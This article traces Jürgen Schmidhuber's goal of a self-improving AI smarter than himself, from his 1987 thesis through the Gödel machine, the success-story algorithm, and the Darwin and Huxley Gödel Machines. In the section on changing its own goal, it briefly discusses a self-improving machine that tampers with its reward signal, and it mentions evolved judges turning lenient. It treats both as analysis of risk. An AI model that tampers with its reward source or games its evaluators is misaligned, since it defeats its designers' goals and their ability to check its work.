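# Jürgen Schmidhuber's goal: build a self-improving AI smarter than himself, then retire

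## The sentence, its earlier wording and the first evidence for it

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's main goal since "age 15 or so" has been "to build a self-improving Artificial Intelligence (AI) smarter than himself ...", according to USI's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a 2017 staff biography from the University of Lugano in Switzerland. KAUST's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a later biography from the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, opens with the same words. CERN's *Schmidhuber, Jürgen*, a speaker's profile from the physics laboratory near Geneva, gives a slightly shorter version.

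Schmidhuber, born in Munich in January 1963, has directed the Swiss AI institute IDSIA since 1995 and the AI Initiative at KAUST since 2021. He is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network he developed with his student Sepp Hochreiter in the 1990s. A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, and an LSTM can retain information over a long sequence, which suits it to speech and text. By 2017 Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook all used it. Schmidhuber treats this success as a by-product. In *Falling Walls*, a first-person essay published in Scientific American in 2017, he wrote that his labs had created such methods "on the way to this goal".

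The goal depends on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system improves itself, including its ability to make further improvements. A closely related term, meta-learning (or learning to learn), means that a program improves its own learning method as well as its performance on a task. Schmidhuber uses both terms strictly. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an interview about his research, he described a network that has learned to classify images from 100 databases. Engineers can teach it a new database very quickly by retraining only its top layer. He calls this transfer learning, because the network reuses old knowledge but its learning procedure doesn't change. In true meta-learning, the system can inspect that procedure, alter any part of it, see the effect and use the result to create a better procedure.

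The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the underlying argument its classic form in 1965, in a passage reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Many people now call this the singularity, a predicted point at which self-improving machines make progress too fast for humans to follow. The argument leaves out how large each improvement would be. If each machine is only a little better at design than the one before, and takes longer to build, progress could be very slow.

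Good also concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey Schmidhuber co-wrote, uses that line as its epigraph. Schmidhuber's "then retire" applies the same idea to his own career.

### From "optimal scientist" to "smarter than himself"

The wording of the sentence has changed over time. In January 2010 destinyland, in *Can Curiosity Be Programmed?*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, quoted Schmidhuber's main scientific ambition as "to build an optimal scientist, then retire". *Jurgen Schmidhuber*, a speaker's biography for a conference in Barcelona the same year, uses nearly the same words. Neither version mentions an age or self-improvement. Both details appear in Brain Preservation Foundation's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, written after Google bought the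 AI company DeepMind in 2014, which dates the ambition to the age of 15 and says the optimal scientist is to come about "through self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A copy of Schmidhuber's homepage from March 2015 has the same wording. By 2017 the sentence no longer mentioned an optimal scientist and had its present form.

"Optimal scientist" was a phrase with a theory behind it. An artificial scientist, in Schmidhuber's sense, is a machine that looks for data which improve its own model of the world. Schmidhuber (2012), in *When creative machines overtake man*, a talk in Lausanne, explained how to reward a machine for doing this. One part of it, the encoder, keeps a compressed record of everything the machine has sensed and done. Whenever the encoder discovers a new regularity, it can store the same history in less space. If the record took up L<sub>before</sub> bits and now takes up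 L<sub>after</sub> bits, the machine receives

reward = L<sub>before</sub> − L<sub>after</sub>.

Another part chooses the machine's actions and learns by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as it can over time. The machine gets no reward for pure noise, which contains no regularity that would shorten the record, or for familiar data, which the encoder has already compressed. It does best by setting up experiments whose results look puzzling at first but turn out to follow a rule.

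In Schmidhuber's account of the history of astronomy on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kepler had many observations of the planets and noticed that they lay roughly on ellipses, so a short description could replace much of the data. Newton's gravity then covered planets and falling stones with one law, and Einstein explained the remaining deviations.

The word "optimal" set a higher standard. In the Lausanne talk Schmidhuber also said that IDSIA had already developed "mathematically optimal" problem solvers, at least as blueprints, though they were not yet practical. One of these is his Gödel machine of 2003, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. In that sense, an optimal scientist would be the best that anyone could build with the resources available. "Smarter than himself" is a much lower standard. It is also vaguer in one respect, because a mathematician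 might prove that a machine is optimal, while somebody has to judge whether it is smarter than Schmidhuber. The new wording is also broader, since the machine no longer has to be a scientist.

The goal probably changed less than this suggests. In 2012, when his biographies still used the phrase "optimal scientist", Schmidhuber already spoke of "building a scientist smarter than myself". Twelve years later he still described the machine as an artificial scientist.

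### The reason he gives

Schmidhuber has explained the goal consistently in talks. As a boy he wanted to become a physicist like Einstein. As a teenager he decided that he would have more effect by building a scientist better than himself and, as he said in Lausanne, "letting him do the remaining work". Retiring, in the sentence, means leaving the machine the problems that he could not solve. In the Scientific American essay he described his motive more bluntly as a wish to "maximize my impact on the world". He spoke to Fridman of multiplying "my tiny little bit of creativity into infinity".

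The plan rests on the odd premise that someone who is not clever enough to solve the riddles of physics is clever enough to build something that can. Schmidhuber jokes about this himself, telling the Lausanne audience that, according to his colleagues, building a scientist smarter than himself should be easy. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for a Spanish audience, Schmidhuber (2024) recalled concluding in his youth that "I'm not very smart, but maybe just smart enough". Self-improvement makes the premise less absurd than it sounds, because the builder only has to design a machine that is good enough to start improving itself and able to keep going, rather than a great physicist.

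Schmidhuber gave a less modest variant in Deutsche Telekom's 2017 *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*. He said that he had been trying since the 1980s to build "something capable of replacing me", and that nobody had reason to worry about it.

"Age 15 or so" points to about 1978, but that date rests on Schmidhuber's own word. In the 2024 talk he said that he had told his mother about the plan in the 1970s and his fellow students in the 1980s, and that they all said he was crazy. This fits the chronology, since he turned 15 in January 1978 and was still 16 when the decade ended. But he was speaking more than forty years after the event, and the 2010 versions of the sentence gave no age. He may well remember correctly, and little depends on whether he was 15 or 18. There is a document for what he did next.

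### The thesis of 1987

That document is *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. The 62-page thesis is dated 14 May 1987, when he was 24. In its abstract, he argued that no small set of algorithms can capture the essence of learning. A learner needs many strategies, each suited to its own context, so he proposed letting the system learn those strategies too. Every problem then becomes at least two problems, solving it and improving the methods for solving it. He added, "Of course we do not want to stop at the first meta-level".

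One of the thesis's two designs starts from genetic programming, a technique for breeding computer programs by trial and selection. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, a technical note on his own work, describes how he applied the technique to itself and calls the result meta-evolution. In outline it goes like this:

1. Take a population of programs, run each one on the task and score the results.
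2. Keep the better programs and make new ones from them by altering or recombining pieces of their code. Repeat many times.
3. In ordinary genetic programming a human writes the rules for altering and recombining, and they stay fixed. Write these rules as programs instead, and breed them as well. A good rule is one that yields good programs.
4. Something must also alter and recombine the rules. Breed that too, and continue upward.

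In slides for a talk, Schmidhuber (2017) labelled the upper levels Meta-GP and Meta-Meta-GP, where "GP" stands for genetic programming. *Meta-Genetic Programming*, a later paper by another researcher, describes the first step up more concretely. Its rules for altering programs are tree-shaped pieces of code that evolve alongside those programs, and the test task is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. The technique works only if the language for writing the rules preserves variety among the programs, because selection can't act on offspring that are all alike. The paper also allows a population of rules to operate on itself, which replaces the endless series of levels with a loop.

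Each added level multiplies the computation required. If one breeding run tests 1,000 programs, doing a separate run for each of 1,000 candidate rules takes a million tests, and adding another level of the same size takes a billion. In his 2026 note, Schmidhuber estimated that computing in 1987 cost about a hundred million times what it costs now.

The thesis's other design, which Schmidhuber called a self-referential associating learning mechanism, drew on neural networks and related methods. The running code he mentions in the abstract is for this design. He implemented a simple language that could refer to itself and extend itself, then put it under pressure to get organised. He acknowledged that the results were "not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference" and that the available computers were clearly too weak to make such cases likely within a reasonable time. He offered the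 thesis more as inspiration than as practical guidance.

Schmidhuber was demonstrably working on the self-improving part of his goal by 1987, but the abstract contains nothing about a machine smarter than its maker or about retiring.

### "The first concrete RSI algorithms"

Schmidhuber has since made a larger claim for the thesis. He called it the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI" in the 2017 slides, and wrote in the 2026 note that it contains "the first concrete RSI algorithms". The claim depends on the word "concrete", which excludes Good, whose remarks Schmidhuber calls informal and speculative, and the mathematician Richard Bellman, who had written about "metapolicies" in 1967. Excluding Good is fair, since he offered an argument and no algorithm. But Schmidhuber has quarrelled with other leading researchers for years over who invented what, and this claim has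 a serious rival.

The rival is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat blamed the failure of his previous program, AM, on its inability to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb, and he built EURISKO to fix this. Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, a journalist's account, explains that the program started with elementary concepts supplied by a human, modified and combined them, and kept those that did best by standards written into its code. Lenat used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the space-war game Traveller, where most of its human opponents surrendered within minutes. Its heuristics were pieces of code that it could change and test, as Ren and colleagues note, so it was working on its own methods as well as on fleets. In an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong,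 Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox call it "one of the first recursively self-improving systems".

Schmidhuber answers that EURISKO needed Lenat. According to Ren and colleagues, he already argued in the thesis that the program's success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive heuristics by hand. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) calls EURISKO a "human-assisted, non-autonomous, self-modifying learner".

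The objection is a good one, because a system that relies on a person to judge which changes were improvements leaves the hardest part of the job to that person. But it does not settle who was first, because EURISKO ran and beat people, while the thesis removed the person only in its design. By Schmidhuber's own admission, the thesis experiments showed no concrete self-reference. He can reasonably claim an early design for a learner that improves itself without human help, perhaps the earliest, although he wrote or co-wrote the histories that give him priority. The first program that modified its own methods was not his, and the 1987 abstract lists EURISKO among the sources of his ideas.

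In the 2003 paper, he listed Lenat's program and his own meta-genetic programming together and described much the same weakness in both. Such methods evaluate a self-change by its observed results and do not push the system towards changes that are provably the best.

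## The Gödel machine of 2003: self-change by proof

A machine with only one lifetime has trouble judging a self-change by its results. To measure the change's value over the rest of its life, it would have to keep the change until the end, leaving no time to try anything else. Schmidhuber proposed using proofs instead. A short proof can sometimes establish how a piece of code will behave over millions of steps, and checking a proof is quick.

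Schmidhuber named the design the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. In Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, a lecture for a general audience, Schmidhuber said that such machines in a certain sense "formalize the informal remarks" of I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion. They are also the most exact version of his own goal, because they replace the vague word "smarter" with a number, the machine's utility, which a rewrite must provably raise.

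### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share the processor. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for useful ways to rewrite the system. Both programs are stored in memory that the machine can overwrite, so a rewrite can change either one.

The proof searcher works from axioms, statements it accepts without proof. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. Reward axioms specify when the machine gains or loses reward, for instance that its total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11". Environment axioms contain what the designer knows about how the world responds, which may be only that its responses follow an unknown probability distribution from a known set. The remaining axioms cover the machine's initial code, its utility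 function, and ordinary arithmetic and probability. The code can contain a complete description of itself because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

To find proofs, the searcher runs small programs called proof techniques. These can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the machine's memory contains at a given moment, so no incorrect step can get in. A proof technique can also store a candidate rewrite, a program called switchprog. An instruction called check() then links proof to action:

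1. It looks at the last line of the current proof. Unless this is a target theorem, a statement that switching to switchprog has higher utility than not switching, nothing happens.
2. If it is one, check() works out whether enough time remains before t<sub>1</sub>, the moment to which the theorem refers.
3. If so, it changes a single bit, the switchbit, from 0 to 1, waits until t<sub>1</sub> has passed and starts switchprog.
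4. Switchprog may now overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher and check() itself.

Switchprog cannot start in any other way.

### What the machine has to prove

In the standard version, utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E<sub>μ</sub>[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of its environment, t the present step, T the last step of its life and r(t) the reward at step t. E<sub>μ</sub> is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities μ. Proof searches use up steps of the machine's life, so the formula already accounts for the time spent on them. A designer could choose a different formula, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average.

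The target theorem compares two values of this function:

u[s(t<sub>1</sub>) with switchbit = 1, Env(t<sub>1</sub>)] > u[s(t<sub>1</sub>) with switchbit = 0, Env(t<sub>1</sub>)]

In words, the machine's expected reward over the rest of its life is higher if it runs switchprog at time t<sub>1</sub> than if it keeps its present code. It doesn't have to calculate either value, only prove which is larger.

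Suppose a machine earns 1 unit of reward every 100 steps. A rewrite would take 50,000 steps, during which the machine earns nothing, and would then let it earn 1 unit every 80 steps. Whether this pays depends on how much life is left:

| Steps left | Reward without the rewrite | Reward with the rewrite | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 11,875 | Switch |
| 250,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | Don't switch |
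| 200,000 | 2,000 | 1,875 | Don't switch |

With 250,000 steps left, the two options are equal, and the target theorem requires a strict gain, so the machine does not switch. Schmidhuber also described a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, which would switch here because it makes any change that provably does no harm.

The table leaves out the possibility that waiting leads to something better. The machine keeps searching while it runs its present code, so the value of not switching has to include any rewrite that the searcher would find later. Suppose the machine with 1,000,000 steps left would need another 100,000 steps to find a rewrite that also takes 50,000 steps to make but then earns 1 unit every 50 steps. Waiting for it brings 1,000 + 17,000 = 18,000 units. Making the modest change first and the better one afterwards brings 17,250 if the search takes just as long, so the machine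 should skip the modest rewrite.

### What "optimal" means

The Global Optimality Theorem extends this point to any utility function that a designer can write down formally. If the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, then executing a switchprog after proving a target theorem always has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one.

The proof takes only a few lines. At t<sub>1</sub> the machine either runs switchprog or keeps searching, and the second option includes every alternative the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of those were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it from trustworthy axioms. Later self-changes need no separate treatment. If a rewrite sped up the solver but ruined the machine's chances of improving again, the expected reward would already reflect that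 loss. The machine therefore needs only one level, instead of the endless series of levels in the 1987 thesis.

Strictly speaking, the proof needs axioms that are true, not just consistent. Consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world, and a machine that relied on them might prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The result is also relative to the utility function and the initial proof searcher. A rewrite that the searcher would never reach in the machine's lifetime is not part of the comparison, however good it is. The theorem holds even for a machine whose searcher never finds a target theorem, so that the machine never changes.

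An optimal Gödel machine need not be clever. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the machine does best by repeating one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. In that environment, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A Gödel machine becomes smarter than its builder only if its rewards depend on being smarter.

### How long the search takes

Schmidhuber organised the search by adapting a method from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Each proof technique is a program with a probability assigned in advance, generally higher for shorter programs. The search runs in phases. In phase i, it tries every technique whose probability P is at least 2<sup>−i</sup>, running each for up to 2<sup>i</sup> × P steps and clearing away its results before trying the next.

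A technique with probability 2<sup>−20</sup>, about one in a million, might need 1,000 steps to produce its proof. It first runs in phase 20, for one step, and its allowance doubles each phase. In phase 29 it gets 512 steps, which is too few, and in phase 30 it gets 1,024 and succeeds. The probabilities of all the techniques add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2<sup>i</sup> steps and the whole search takes at most about 2<sup>31</sup>, or roughly two billion.

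The search can therefore take about two million times as long as the technique alone. It is still optimal in the technical sense, because this factor doesn't grow as the problems get harder, and the usual way of comparing algorithms ignores constant factors. But constant factors matter for a machine with a limited life. If the same technique had a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup>, the search might need up to 2<sup>111</sup> steps, which at a billion steps a second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

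Methods developed by Marcus Hutter, whose work one of Schmidhuber's grants supported, have the same weakness. Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that weights a class of possible environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It generally needs unlimited computing power. A time-limited version, AIXI(t,l), first examines every proof up to a certain length, using a searcher that it can never change. Schmidhuber estimated that the constant slowdowns in such fixed methods are typically far greater than 10<sup>1000</sup>. A Gödel machine could start with AIXI(t,l) as its problem solver, replace it, and speed up its own proof searcher as well. This is an advantage in theory, but the machine has to find its first useful proof with its original, slow searcher. Schmidhuber suggested giving it useful theorems as extra axioms and letting it build new proof techniques from earlier ones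 that had worked.

### Changing its own goal

The machine can rewrite all its software, including its utility function, but under Schmidhuber's rule it must judge any new utility function by its current one. This addresses the worry that it would give itself an easier goal. Suppose a machine is rewarded for sorting parcels and considers a new utility function that awards a billion units a step for doing nothing. By its current function, an idle machine would sort no parcels and receive no reward, so the machine rejects the change. It could, for example, accept a simpler formula that leads to the same decisions with less computation.

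The rule protects the machine's goals whether they are good or bad. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, warned that a badly chosen utility function would lead the machine towards a "poor" program. A subtler problem arises because reward, in the standard version, is a signal that the machine receives. If the machine could prove that interfering with the source of the signal would bring in more reward than sorting parcels, the interference would count as an improvement under the old goal.

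### Improvements it cannot prove

Schmidhuber concedes that the machine has to ignore a useful rewrite if it can't prove the rewrite's usefulness. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind leaves some true statements about arithmetic unprovable, and true statements about rewrites can be unprovable too. One can even construct environments where the machine can never prove a target theorem. A real machine, with limited time and memory, would miss many more improvements.

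Schmidhuber's defence is that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This seems hasty, because people constantly adopt methods that worked well in trials without any proof that they will go on working. A Gödel machine can also learn from trials, but only if its axioms connect past evidence to future reward, and it must still prove that a change is worth making.

A more serious objection comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of other agents very similar to themselves, and described a problem they called the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) applied it to the Gödel machine in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Both papers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute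 (MIRI) in Berkeley, California.

Suppose machine A could rewrite itself as machine B, which has the same axioms but a better proof searcher. A can't list the rewrites that B will make, because B has yet to find them. A therefore needs a general argument that they will be useful. The argument is that B will rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, and that whatever B proves is true. But B's axioms are also A's axioms, so A would have to prove that everything provable from its own axioms is true. That would include proving that the axioms are consistent, meaning that 0 = 1 can't be derived from them. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends the result to single statements. If a system can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true", it can already prove X. A therefore can't establish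 in advance that whatever B proves is true.

Simply adding the missing trust as an axiom makes the system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an agent that wants a button pressed at some point and doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way its goal will be met, so it does nothing. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

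None of this refutes the Global Optimality Theorem, which only covers rewrites that the machine has proved useful, but it might prove very few. Fallenstein and Soares think the problem goes further, because the machine has to compare each rewrite with carrying on unchanged, and the unchanged machine is itself a Gödel machine. If its axioms were inconsistent, it could "prove" anything, and might happen to adopt the best policy. The machine can't rule this out, so they conclude that it can't prove any action strictly better than carrying on.

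That conclusion doesn't hold in every case. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine can earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, while its initial solver is still busy with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. No policy can beat the maximum, so the machine can prove that it should start pressing at once, without trusting any later proofs. But the new program in that example only has to press a lever. When the new program is another self-improver that acts on its own proofs, the natural argument for switching to it depends on those proofs being right, so the objection applies fully. Recursive self-improvement requires this kind of switch. A machine with a finite life could in principle work through everything its successor might do, but this would usually take more time than the rewrite could save.

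Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In the first, a machine gives each successor slightly weaker axioms that it can trust, but a machine that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. The second uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which can trust the next about a limited class of statements, such as "up to time n, the AI does not destroy the world". This permits any number of rewrites in their own model, but they could not extend the result to the Gödel machine.

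Probabilistic reasoning may offer another way around the obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport report in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They also sketch some basic positive results for such agents. These results don't carry over directly to the 2003 design, which maximises expected reward but acts only on proved theorems about what to expect.

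### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, led the effort to build a working Gödel machine. When he and Schmidhuber published their 2011 paper, they knew of no full implementation. They had built a virtual machine, a program that acts as a computer, to run code that can inspect and change itself. In doing so, they found that the original formulas were awkward to program.

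Steunebrink and Schmidhuber therefore replaced the sum over future time steps with continuations, which are explicit records of what a program will do next. The new target theorem compares the continuation "wait until time t, then run switchprog" with "carry on as usual". To use it, the machine can generate a candidate rewrite, such as a standard code optimization, and try both continuations on a copy of its state until the comparison is settled or time runs out. They also made explicit in the formula that the machine always scores a future state with its present utility function, even if that state contains a different one. They estimated that adding a proof searcher to an existing program might take half the processing time, which a computer twice as fast would make up for. These changes made the design easier to build, but the paper doesn't report any rewrites that a machine found by proof.

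The pair followed it in 2012 with a book chapter on the theory of programs that inspect themselves. Its title, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, suggests that the machine had not yet been built. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same book, Wang and Goertzel describe the machine as a formal model that is "theoretically optimal under certain assumptions".

The following year, in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, Steunebrink described a working system called Sleight, whose programs can read and change their own code and internal state while they run (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*). On an ordinary desktop computer, they had about 50 million opportunities a second to do so. He considered that part of the problem solved. He was still working on a description of the system's own workings that the machine could use in proofs,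 and he named Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He was "not too optimistic" about starting a Gödel machine and waiting for the singularity, and thought people might have to raise AI systems more like children.

Nobody appears to have completed a full Gödel machine since then, but self-change by proof still has supporters. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in program verification and large language models justifies returning to self-modifying systems, and proposes that every modification carry a proof. Such a proof could establish that the system keeps some chosen property, which is a much more modest task than showing that no better rewrite is worth waiting for. The best-known recent programs to use the name, the Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines, rely on tests instead of proofs.

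## Self-change by test, from the 1990s to 2026

Before Schmidhuber turned to proofs, he tried to make programs improve themselves by judging changes on results alone. In 1994 he proposed "incremental self-improvement", in which a program can rewrite its own learning method during a single life that never restarts. Because there are no restarts, every judgment of a rewrite has to be provisional. The success-story algorithm therefore keeps a change only while reward has come in faster since the change than before it.

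### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) described the rule in detail. Before each self-change, the program saves what it is about to overwrite. At a checkpoint, the algorithm compares the reward per step since the latest change with the reward per step since the change before that, or over the program's whole life if there was no earlier change. If the latest rate isn't higher, the algorithm restores what that change overwrote and repeats the comparison one change further back.

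Suppose a program has earned 100 units of reward by step 1,000, or 0.10 per step. It changed itself at step 400, when it had earned 30 units, and again at step 800, when it had earned 80. It has earned 70 units in the 600 steps since the first change, a rate of about 0.117, and 20 units in the 200 steps since the second, a rate of 0.10. The algorithm undoes the second change because the rate since then is lower than the rate since the first. It keeps the first change because 0.117 is higher than the lifetime rate of 0.10.

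Suppose instead that the program had reached 110 units. The rates would be 0.15 since step 800, 0.133 since step 400 and 0.11 over the whole life, so the algorithm would keep both changes. The same earlier change would now have a rate of 0.133 instead of 0.117. The algorithm rewards a program for learning to learn by crediting the earlier change with rewards that came after the later one, which it may have made possible.

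Schmidhuber and his co-authors tested the rule in small simulated worlds. In one experiment, a program had to find routes to as many as seven goals in a maze of 23 by 23 squares. At its best setting, the learning method alone needed about 1.82 million steps for the whole series of tasks. With the success-story algorithm added, it needed about 873,000 steps and ended with 63 changes in force instead of 996.

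Another experiment came closer to recursive self-improvement. The program consisted of probabilities for choosing simple instructions, and one of those instructions altered the probabilities, including its own. The program had to compute formulas of increasing difficulty, from x + y up to (x + y − z)<sup>8</sup>. After about 100 million trials it computed the hardest formula almost perfectly, whereas random search would have needed about 10<sup>17</sup>. Only about 200 of its roughly 500,000 self-changes remained in effect. Early on, the program sharply increased how often it modified itself, and it cut back near the end, when there was little left to learn. The experimenters had helped by raising the difficulty gradually, so the comparison with random search somewhat overstates the method's advantage.

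In the most elaborate test, two agents had to fetch keys and open doors for each other before either could reach a goal. At first they reached a goal about once every 300,000 cycles. After 130,000 trials they were about 60 times faster.

Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say in general how fast such a program would improve, or whether it would ever find the best strategy. The rule also has no control group, so if the world happens to become easier just after a useless change, the change survives until later evidence counts against it. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, called the approach "a very simple but general method waiting to be re-discovered". According to his 2026 note, computing cost 100,000 times more at the time of the original experiments than it does now.

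### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Cheap computing and large language models revived the approach in 2025. By then programmers were using coding agents, which combine a language model with ordinary software that gives it tools and instructions and organises its work. Because that software is code, a coding agent can edit it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that edits its own code in this way. The team came from Jeff Clune's group at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Tokyo company Sakana AI.

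The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following cycle:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. Have the parent study the logs of its own test results and propose one new feature for itself.
3. Have the parent write that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
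4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and give the strongest candidates a larger test of 200.
5. Add the child to the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

The last step differs from the success-story algorithm, which discards a change once reward slows. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a stricter rule might have discarded the line that led to that agent.

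After 80 cycles, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test that involves changing existing Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were the sort a competent engineer might make. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a language model pick the best attempt. The improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used during the run, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

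A single DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The DGM improved how it used its language model, but the model itself stayed fixed, as did the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

To test how much of the gain came from self-improvement, the team also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits, so better agents never took over the job of improving agents. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), a later analysis of the published results, lists this version's final SWE-bench score as 39%, against 50% for the full system. Roughly 19 of the 30 points gained therefore didn't require recursion. A version that kept improving itself but had no archive reached only 23%, so self-improvement helped, but keeping a varied collection of agents mattered more.

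### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The DGM favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that agents that are good at programming are also good at improving themselves. In October 2025, Schmidhuber's group at KAUST tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) by measuring how well the scores the DGM relied on predicted the best result among an agent's descendants. The correlation was only 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot (1 would be perfect).

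Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is simple:

promise = tests passed by the whole clade ÷ tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agent A has passed 12 of its 20 tests and its descendants have passed 20 of 60, so its clade has passed 32 of 80, or 40%. Agent B has passed 9 of 20 and its descendants have passed 39 of 60, so its clade has passed 48 of 80, or 60%. The DGM's scoring would favour A as a parent, while the HGM's would favour B.

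HGM sometimes passes over the clade with the highest estimate, because a clade with few tests may be better than its results suggest. It draws a random number for each clade from a range centred near that clade's estimate, and picks the clade with the highest number. The range is wider for clades with fewer tests. HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing. Wang and colleagues recomputed the clade estimate's correlation without the results most directly tied to the outcome they were predicting, and got 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot.

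They then compared the HGM with the DGM and with SICA, another coding agent that edits itself. All three began with the same agent, which solved 40% of the SWE-bench tasks and 20.3% of the Polyglot tasks, and each could run up to 800 tests.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Stopped by errors | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
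| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The savings in time are large, but the lead in accuracy is only two tasks out of 60, 34 (56.7%) against 32 (53.3%). A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks gives firmer evidence of improvement. After 8,000 tests, the score had risen from 53.2% to 61.4% (266 tasks to 307). On tasks from a related test that the agent had never seen, it scored 40.1%, against 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for a leading agent designed by people, all using the same language model. "Human-level" is a fair description of that result if it refers only to the design of coding agents.

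The HGM is less closely linked to Schmidhuber's 2003 machine than its name suggests. Wang and colleagues proved that a system which knew the true promise of every clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, but only under the assumptions that the final agent's score is all that matters, every test can be repeated under identical conditions, and searching for proofs uses no resources. The 2003 design needs none of these assumptions. The HGM has only an estimate of each clade's promise and, like the DGM, leaves the language model unchanged.

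### Successors in 2026

Several later systems can change parts that the DGM kept fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses the assumption that skill at a task and skill at self-improvement are the same thing. This is plausible for programming, where self-improvement is itself a programming task, but much less so for other work. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in one program, and either part can change.

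*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the judges evolve too. One run produced a scientific-paper writer along with two kinds of reviewer, and another produced a theorem prover along with a grader. This extends the approach to work that no fixed test can score, but a rising score may only mean that the judge has become more lenient. The experiments therefore included separate evaluations on material held back from the search.

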